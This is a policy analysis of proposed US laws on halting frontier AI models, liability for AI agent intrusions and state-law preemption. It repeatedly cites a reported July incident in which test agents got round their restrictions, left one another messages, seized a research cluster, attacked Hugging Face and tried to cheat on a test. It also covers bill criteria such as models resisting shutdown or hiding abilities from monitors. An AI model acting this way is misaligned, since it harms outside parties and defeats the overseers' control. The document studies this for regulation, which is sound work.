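The secretary would need evidence for such a finding, and compulsory audits could provide some of it. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

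The licensed assessors of very large developers would also judge whether the framework was good enough. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* distinguishes adequacy from compliance. A company could pass the annual audit by following a weak framework, although Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either, so two competent assessors could easily disagree. Assessors would still have a reason to be careful, because Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair.

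When an assessor recommends a repair, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the assessor then has seven days to judge the response. The bill does not directly require the developer to make the repair, though Commerce's regulations might. If the assessor concludes that the danger is imminent and catastrophic, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. Commerce can also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, a power that would have been useful in late July.

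The annual audits would start at least a year after the bill became law, and the licensed assessments probably later. The emergency power has no delayed start, so for at least the first year a secretary could halt a model without having seen any of the audits the bill requires.

### Anthropic's draft and a judge's approval

Anthropic's private draft would let Commerce ask for a halt but leave the decision to a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts, the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The "near-term" requirement makes the draft somewhat clearer about timing than the FRONTIER Act, but the draft covers fewer dangers, omitting chemical and nuclear weapons. All other agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

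Going to a judge need not be slow, because federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within a day, sometimes before the other side has answered. Evidence would be a bigger problem, since Commerce might have only a short incident report and a judge would have little technical knowledge to fill the gaps. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design because Commerce forced two of its models offline without going to court.

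### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. These could allow a hospital that relied on the model to keep working.

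The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order action once a "covered incident" had occurred. The category includes:

- at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct the developer or operator did not intend;
- interference with an instruction to shut down;
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitors;
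- loss of control.

The casualty figure is lower than the FRONTIER Act's, and some of the categories require no damage. But the secretary could act only after an incident, so a test showing that a model was about to become dangerous would not be enough.

The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the agency could inspect its premises to confirm that it had obeyed. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill requires the action to be proportionate, but sets no expiry date and lists no conditions for lifting an order.

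### Blocking releases and pausing development

The Senate draft appeared narrower from outside the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could go to federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power officials would have.

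The much broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, according to Crowell & Moring, bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. No official would have to find that a particular model was dangerous. The criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down.

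Existing models meet at least some of those criteria. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If a model had to meet only one criterion, the ban could cover products that millions of people use. The length of the pause would also depend on how quickly Congress and the president could create an agency, so a dispute over its budget could extend the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

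### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Amodei's essay, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out five principles for legislation. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

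WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This goes further than his company's draft bill, which covers a model's release or use, according to Baker Botts. Power over training would let officials act before a dangerous model was finished, but they would have to predict its capabilities, which is harder than testing a finished model.

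His most unusual proposal is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable new model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up development of the next, and to give people time to study each model. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety research.

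If training took no time, a 14-day waiting rule would allow about 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day rule about six and a 90-day rule about four. Because training does take time, the rule would have little effect now but more later, as AI shortened the other steps. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would instead prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place.

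Because the wait applies automatically, an official could not use it to single out a company. But it would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and a developer could try to avoid it by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic follows its own 14-day rule, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. The objection is right about the voluntary rule, but under a law, the embedded evaluators that Amodei also proposes could check the company's records. They would still need a clear definition of safety research.

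### Altman and Brockman's alternative

A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to keep people in control while developers continue to build smarter AI. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

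They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to track during training, but it depends on the text and on how the model divides text into pieces. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It is also a poor measure of danger, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they hack.

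Amodei and OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, agree that passing a threshold should require proof of better safety. But Altman and Brockman rely on agreement among the laboratories and do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored a limit. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until those details exist, Amodei's proposal is much more useful to a legislator.

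### The July incident under each test

Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could still allow a halt, because both concern what a model might do next. The table assumes that each proposal was already law and that OpenAI told the government what it knew on each date.

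| Proposal | Late May, when an OpenAI team saw the agents' unauthorised behaviour | 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not available | Arguably available until OpenAI secured the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not available | Possible, if a judge accepted the evidence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not available | Doubtful because of the exemption for testing |
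| Senate draft | No release to block | No release of the main model to block |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training already paused, unless the new agency existed | The same |
| Amodei's essay | Depends on the thresholds | Depends on the thresholds |
| Altman and Brockman's essay | No government power | No government power |

On 20 July the evidence would probably have supported a provisional order from the commerce secretary. About 700 agents had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, without human direction, and agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Many developers download models and data from Hugging Face, so malicious changes there could have spread widely. OpenAI could have answered that the agents obtained only limited private data and were mostly trying to cheat on a test. A 90-day order would have been hard to defend once OpenAI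 had quarantined the main model's weights.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the argument would have been about the words "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have said that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test throughout. Homeland Security could have replied, more sensibly, that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. OpenAI could also have argued that the bill covers only models that a company offers to third parties, and that the main model was not one of them. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connected the bill with OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, but the bill's draft is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had probably written the exemption before they knew that a test had gone wrong. They could fix it by stating that an incident counts as soon as a model affects a system outside the test.

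A halt ordered on 20 July would have been too late to stop the main intrusion, which had ended a week earlier. An order in late May could have stopped it, but officials could have learned only that agents had got round some restrictions and were leaving one another messages. This evidence would have fallen far short of showing a risk of $1 billion in damage.

### Where to set the threshold

The July breach illustrates the problem with a high threshold. As *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt a model only for dangers much larger than those a developer must report. If a model had copied itself to computers around the world, a finding that the risk was imminent would come too late to help much.

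A low threshold makes it easier for officials to halt a model on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and Commerce this year raised both concerns. A $1 billion threshold would require officials to make a specific claim that a court could examine, though it would not prevent bad faith.

The likelihood of a harm matters as much as its size, though the dispute is usually about size. If a halt costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth ordering when the chance of that loss is above 5%. For a possible loss of $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.05%. The phrase "foreseeable and material" sets no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether the secretary should act at 5% or wait for 50%.

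The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the secretary, before he makes a full finding, to apply any methods he has published. But it does not require him to publish any, so a secretary who publishes none has less to do before making that finding. Congress should require publication.

It should also match the threshold to the severity of the order. The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders, but requires the finding of imminent catastrophe even for those. Evidence that agents had defeated an important control could reasonably be enough for an order to disconnect a test environment from the internet, keep the logs and explain an unauthorised message board. Such an order would be a small burden on a developer, and in May it might have prevented the attack. Suspending a whole model for months should continue to require evidence of a catastrophic risk.

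### Hearings and the courts

The Constitution sometimes allows the government to stop a business activity before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine at once when they found an immediate danger, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Halting a model without notice could therefore be lawful if a hearing followed soon enough.

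The FRONTIER Act's review usefully requires the secretary to give the developer the information he relied on and to show that adequate evidence supports the order. But he also appoints the hearing officer and makes the decision. The Act's thirty-day timeline is slow compared with food safety law, under which a company can have a hearing within two days of a compulsory recall order.

No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never examine the evidence for it, though the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A judge reviewing a final order would ask whether the secretary had considered the evidence and explained the decision, which is an easier standard to meet than proving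 the danger.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary of homeland security to reconsider. The secretary must answer within five days, and no answer counts as a refusal. The developer can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The same 48-hour and five-day deadlines apply when the FAA suspends a pilot's licence in an emergency, but a separate body, the NTSB, reviews the decision. Combining independent review within a week with the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates would protect developers better than either bill does.

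### Free speech

A developer could also argue that a halt violates the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning orders that stop speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected. If a model's answers count as speech, a 45-day order with no ordinary court review would be very hard to defend. Anthropic's draft would be much easier to defend because the government would have to persuade a judge first.

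The government would reply that it was restricting what a model does rather than the ideas it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about software that unlocked DVDs. The court treated the software as speech but upheld restrictions on it because of what the software did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

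The government's position would be strongest in a case like July's, because agents breaking into another company's servers are not expressing anything to the public, and halting internal tests takes no information away from readers. Its position would be weakest if officials shut down a popular chatbot over a few dangerous answers, since people also use the chatbot to read about politics and write books. An order limited to the model's hacking abilities would be easier to defend.

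### Which agency is competent to decide

The proposals rely on different departments for technical expertise. The FRONTIER Act uses Commerce, the Kill Switch Act uses Homeland Security, and Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill would have used the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes Hawley's bill as a compulsory testing programme with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply.

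The Commerce Department is probably the best choice to hold the power to halt a model, because its testing centre, CAISI, already examines frontier models. But the FRONTIER Act gives that power to the secretary, who has to consult a new under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice, and who would also appoint that official. A purely political halt would be harder if the under secretary had to sign the technical finding and the secretary then decided what to do about it.

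David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, compared Amodei's plans to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The comparison fits a permit requirement for every model better than it fits an emergency power that officials might use once in several years.

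Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raises a stronger objection. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down. The usual safeguards are expiry dates, published findings and independent review. The FRONTIER Act includes the first two, at least for final orders, and also requires the secretary to send every order to Congress within three days.

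### Open-weight models

All of these powers depend on the developer being able to switch the model off, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and others who knowingly act with them. The order might force a hosting site to remove the files, but it would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded them, and it would have no practical effect on someone abroad.

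A company that publishes a model's weights cannot maintain the ability to shut down copies on other people's computers, so a strict rule under the Kill Switch Act would stop large American companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. The bill requires Homeland Security to consider how companies make weights available when it defines which models are covered, so the department could exempt models with published weights. The shutdown rule would then not cover the models that are hardest to stop.

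A halt would therefore have to come before the model's weights are published. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order against a planned release, and the Senate draft's power to block releases could be used the same way. After publication, a court could still make the developer pay for damage it was legally liable for.

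## Liability for damage and the future of state laws

Another option is to make developers pay for the harm their models cause, without restricting training or releases. Supporters expect the threat of large damages to make companies more careful. Senator Josh Hawley described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Officials would not have to predict which models were dangerous. But if a developer's agent entered another company's systems, that company would have to win its case, which existing law makes difficult.

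### Why existing law fits agent break-ins badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, is a criminal law, but it also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. Its main hacking offences apply only if the defendant intentionally entered a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

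If an OpenAI employee had broken in deliberately as part of the job, a court could have treated the employee's intent as the company's. But according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. OpenAI therefore cannot blame the program, but the program also has no intent that a court could attribute to OpenAI.

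Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way round this in *AI Gone Rogue*. One clause of the Act covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could be reckless. That sounds right, but the clause still requires the entry itself to be intentional.

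The two cited precedents are limited because both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and done more damage than he intended. In 2021 a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that had harmed his car.

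No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI model causes an intrusion. On 5 August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) points out that those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling provides little guidance on agents that act on their own. President Trump's June order on frontier models directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

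A negligence claim does not require intent, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of reasonable care and that a breach caused foreseeable harm. The harm was fairly foreseeable, since an OpenAI team had seen in May that agents were getting round their restrictions. The duty would be harder to prove. Courts readily find a duty to avoid injuring strangers or damaging their property, but many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Much of Hugging Face's loss was probably financial, such as the time its staff spent investigating and securing its servers.

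Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, sometimes even if it took reasonable care. The Florida court let such claims proceed in the Character.AI lawsuit in 2025. But these claims usually concern something a company has sold or supplied, and OpenAI never released the main model involved in the July breach.

By early November, two lawsuits against OpenAI relied on other legal theories, according to Dickinson Wright. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. The computer-crime law generally lets the owner of an affected computer sue, so the group may have to show that it is entitled to bring that claim. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, and Sam Altman personally, under a consumer-protection theory. Legal scholar Wilf-Townsend told MLex (2026) that it made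 sense for states to use such flexible laws in their investigations, but that more specific AI laws were still needed.

### The liability proposals

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate liability tests for operators, which run agents, and developers, which build them. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and it failed to add reasonable safeguards. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

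OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. It could hardly deny knowing that the agents could hack, because it was measuring their hacking ability. The dispute would therefore be about safeguards. OpenAI could point to the restrictions on its test environments, and Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI had resumed testing after an outage that staff did not understand. Hugging Face would probably have the better argument.

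The drafting needs care, though. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it is unclear how an agent could do that. Hawley has described the test as whether companies design or deploy agents recklessly, which makes more sense. The 1986 Act also bars civil suits over negligent software design. Unless Congress lifts that bar for AI agents, a victim might not be able to sue under the developer test.

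Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Crowell & Moring list it, along with the Hawley-Murphy bill, among the proposals that would let victims sue over hacking by agents. The draft would help a company like Hugging Face most if it covered financial losses, applied to models still in testing and did not require proof of intent. The defences it allows will matter just as much. If developers could escape liability by showing that they took reasonable care, the case would again depend on their safeguards. A defence for unpredictable behaviour by an agent could defeat many claims, since such behaviour is the main problem.

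Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft contains a duty of care, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. But such a duty does not by itself give victims a right to sue. Federal courts seldom infer that right unless Congress has clearly granted it, so enforcement might be left to the government. The duty also might not cover incidents like the July breach, which was far from a catastrophe. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has described the talks as concerning biological and nuclear threats.

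| Legal route | Who may sue | Main point in dispute | Prospects for Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking law today | Victims; federal prosecutors | Whether OpenAI intended the entry | Poor |
| Negligence today | Victims | Whether there is a duty to prevent financial loss | Uncertain; depends on the state |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general; probably victims | Whether safeguards were reasonable | Good, if the bar on software-design suits goes |
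| CLAIM Act | Third parties harmed by AI | Depends on the final defences | Probably better than today |
| Senate draft | Unsettled | Whether the design aimed to prevent catastrophe | Poor |

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 goes further. It would make developers liable for financial as well as physical harm, in some cases without proof of carelessness (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which are a real concern for customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A contract between OpenAI and a customer could not take away Hugging Face's right to sue, but it could move the cost from OpenAI to a much smaller company.

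RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that heavy liability would slow American developers in their race with China, and compares such liability to charging a car maker when robbers use its car to escape. The comparison works when a human hacker misuses a model, but it doesn't fit the July incident, in which the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

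A more serious worry is that liability could discourage safety testing. Developers and governments need to know what a model can do without its safeguards. If courts treated lowering safeguards for a test as reckless in itself, a cautious company might test less. Courts should instead ask how well the company contained the test. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved them before lowering any safeguard. These records would help in court, and preparing them might also lead someone to notice a weak barrier in time to fix it.

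### Proof, money and timing

A victim seeking damages has to know that it was attacked, and by whom. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic found the intrusions only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure. In May an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a software registry, to suspend new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names, and OpenAI said it was investigating. A registry seeking damages would need much better evidence, most of which would be in the developer's logs.

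Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order the developer to hand over those logs. Congress could also require developers that fail to keep them to prove that their agents were not responsible. But incident-reporting rules can make a victim's case harder to prove. Under the protection in Moran's reporting bill, for example, Hugging Face would have to prove the facts in OpenAI's report from other evidence.

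Liability also deters too little when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a test that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect the tests before setting a price. US law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident, although it also caps what they owe. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that came close to catastrophe, so that developers pay for some of the risk while they still have the money.

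Liability also cannot stop an attack in progress, and a lawsuit can take years. If Hugging Face sued today, OpenAI might have trained several new generations of models before a verdict. Hawley predicts that companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train agents if they knew they were liable. That seems likely for ordinary break-ins, where a developer can expect to survive and pay the damages, but for the worst harms, liability is a poor substitute for testing or a power to halt a model.

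### Which state laws Congress might displace

The bills differ more on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, than on liability. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states adopt stricter rules, or it can bar states from going beyond the federal standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The president cannot preempt state laws by executive order, but in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

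The June draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office said this would displace a California law on disclosing training data and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal replacements.

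| Proposal | State laws displaced | What states would keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June draft | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | General laws; laws on the use and deployment of models |
| FRONTIER Act, as reportedly revised | AI laws less stringent than the federal one | Stricter laws |
| Senate draft | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Apparently, other state laws |

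According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the June draft would not have blocked ordinary negligence suits, because it preserved general laws. But general laws are hard to distinguish from laws on development. Florida is asking a court, under its general law, to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. OpenAI could argue that such an order regulates development. The draft would also have prevented states from writing new rules for laboratory tests like those in July, because it preserved their authority over specific AI activities only from deployment onwards.

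According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would displace only less stringent state laws. This would set a national minimum, but judges would have to decide what "less stringent" means. California gives developers more time to report an incident than the FRONTIER Act would, but it also requires summaries of internal risk assessments. Comparing the laws clause by clause would make more sense than keeping or discarding each one whole.

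In June, Anthropic said states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Its draft bill, which it confirmed in October, would override some state laws. The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

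One argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set national policy. Complying with different state definitions and deadlines also takes up the developer's staff time, and federal officials can use classified intelligence that a state office would not see. Trahan argued for a "single, clear national standard" when she introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to WestfordCAT's *Trahan urges Congress to approve the FRONTIER Act after AI security breaches* (2026).

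Differences between state laws on frontier safety, however, have imposed only a modest burden so far. California and New York define incidents the same way, and their main obligations fall on a handful of very rich companies. The case for keeping state laws is also stronger while Congress has passed nothing to replace them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act.

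A national minimum is the better choice for now, since it would give companies a common baseline while letting states fix gaps that Congress missed. If Congress decides to override state laws entirely, the override should take effect only when the federal duties do. The FRONTIER Act delays its audits, so an immediate override could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have today.

### Prospects in the new Congress

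Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they have not decided who will write an AI law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer won the Democratic leadership election on 1 December against Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not said what he prefers. A special panel could bring scattered expertise together, but the existing committees could still delay its bills unless it had authority to send them to the floor.

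AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on preemption either. Scott Wiener, a new House member, wrote California's frontier safety law as a state senator and will vote on whether to preempt it.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The FRONTIER Act had a total of 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

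Hawley would probably vote for a liability law, but *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes him as at odds with much of his party. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Republicans are reluctant to block, such as the annual defence bill. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in January 2021, though some Republicans might not support one that included AI rules.

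A standalone law will therefore probably need terms that Trump can accept, and preemption is the most valuable thing Democrats can offer him. Preemption may also become more valuable to the industry. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. If those states pass their own frontier laws in 2027, developers will have more reason to press Trump to sign a federal law that preempts them. But the same victories give Democrats less reason to accept a freeze on state laws.

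## What delayed releases cost and what they gain

President Trump's main objection to new rules is that they would slow American developers down and help China. Most of the controls in the bills would cause at least some delay. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what each day of waiting costs and how much harm the delay is likely to prevent. As a formula, a delay of d days pays if:

p × r × H > d × c

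Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, r is the chance that the delay finds and fixes it, and H is the harm the flaw would otherwise cause. The variable c is the net daily cost of the delay to the developer, its users, and defenders such as the security teams that use models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

These numbers are illustrative. A 30-day delay at $20 million a day costs $600 million. If a serious flaw would cause $1 billion of harm, the delay is worthwhile only if p × r, the chance that the model has the flaw and reviewers fix it, exceeds 0.6. A 50% chance of a flaw would be too low even if reviewers were certain to fix it. If the flaw would cause $100 billion of harm, p × r only has to exceed 0.006. A 2% chance of a flaw and a 40% chance of fixing it give 0.008, which is enough.

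A delay in which nobody tests the model prevents none of the expected harm, however long it lasts. If there is a 2% chance of a $100 billion harm, the expected harm is $2 billion, so one more day of delay at a cost of $20 million is worthwhile only if it prevents more than an additional 1% of that $2 billion. A day of testing might achieve that in the first week but not in the tenth.

The formula treats a $100 billion loss as exactly 100 times as bad as a $1 billion loss. That is a poor assumption when the harm is irreversible, because a country can recover from many $1 billion losses but perhaps not from one disaster that kills a large number of people. A developer that waits can also still release the model later, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them. Both points favour more delay than the formula implies.

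A delay prevents less harm if another company releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. The formula also omits what developers and officials learn, which could favour either delay or release. Testing one model may reveal problems in its successors, but so may releasing it to millions of users.

The formula also adds up everyone's costs and benefits. A developer that bore the whole cost of the delay but had to pay for only a tenth of a $100 billion harm would wait only if p × r exceeded 0.06, ten times the threshold for society as a whole. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

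### What a day of delay costs

The best public evidence on c comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), or about $184 million a day. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of that revenue.

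A delay would have cost Anthropic less than 80% of its revenue, because most customers would have kept using an older model. Revenue growth is a better guide to the loss. Anthropic earned about $57 million a day more in the third quarter than in the second. If new models produced all of that growth, withholding them for the whole quarter would have cost about that much per day. The loss could have been smaller, because customers were also finding more uses for existing models, or larger if customers had left for a better rival.

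Anthropic's customers can leave fairly easily. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much people used its models, and Grandhi notes that many customers have no long-term contract. Its costs are much less flexible. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, or around 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly on computing. It must make many of those payments even if it does not use the capacity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Each lost sale therefore costs Anthropic almost the full price, although it could use the idle chips for research.

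The loss to society may be smaller. If a customer switches from Claude to ChatGPT for a month, OpenAI gains much of what Anthropic loses, and the customer loses only the difference in quality and the time spent switching. But customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it, and revenue figures do not include that extra value.

Nobody appears to have measured c properly, so the table shows how large p × r must be for a 30-day delay to be worthwhile at three possible values of c.

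| Net daily cost | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| $20 million | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| $57 million | Never pays | 0.17 | 0.017 |

The required probability is about eleven times higher at the highest cost than at the lowest, and a hundred times higher at the smallest harm than at the largest. Officials would therefore learn more from better estimates of the possible harm than from more precise figures for lost sales.

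Anthropic did not choose the timing of the 18-day restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so the restriction should be a good test of c, but its effect is hard to find in the company's accounts. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and the restriction did not cover older Claude models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% that quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

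Monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to an estimate by the analyst Henry Blodget cited in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The shutdown may have driven some customers away, but by September Fable 5 had been back for two months. Anthropic's filing mentions seasonal effects. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points instead to unpopular versions of Claude Opus and strong competition from OpenAI.

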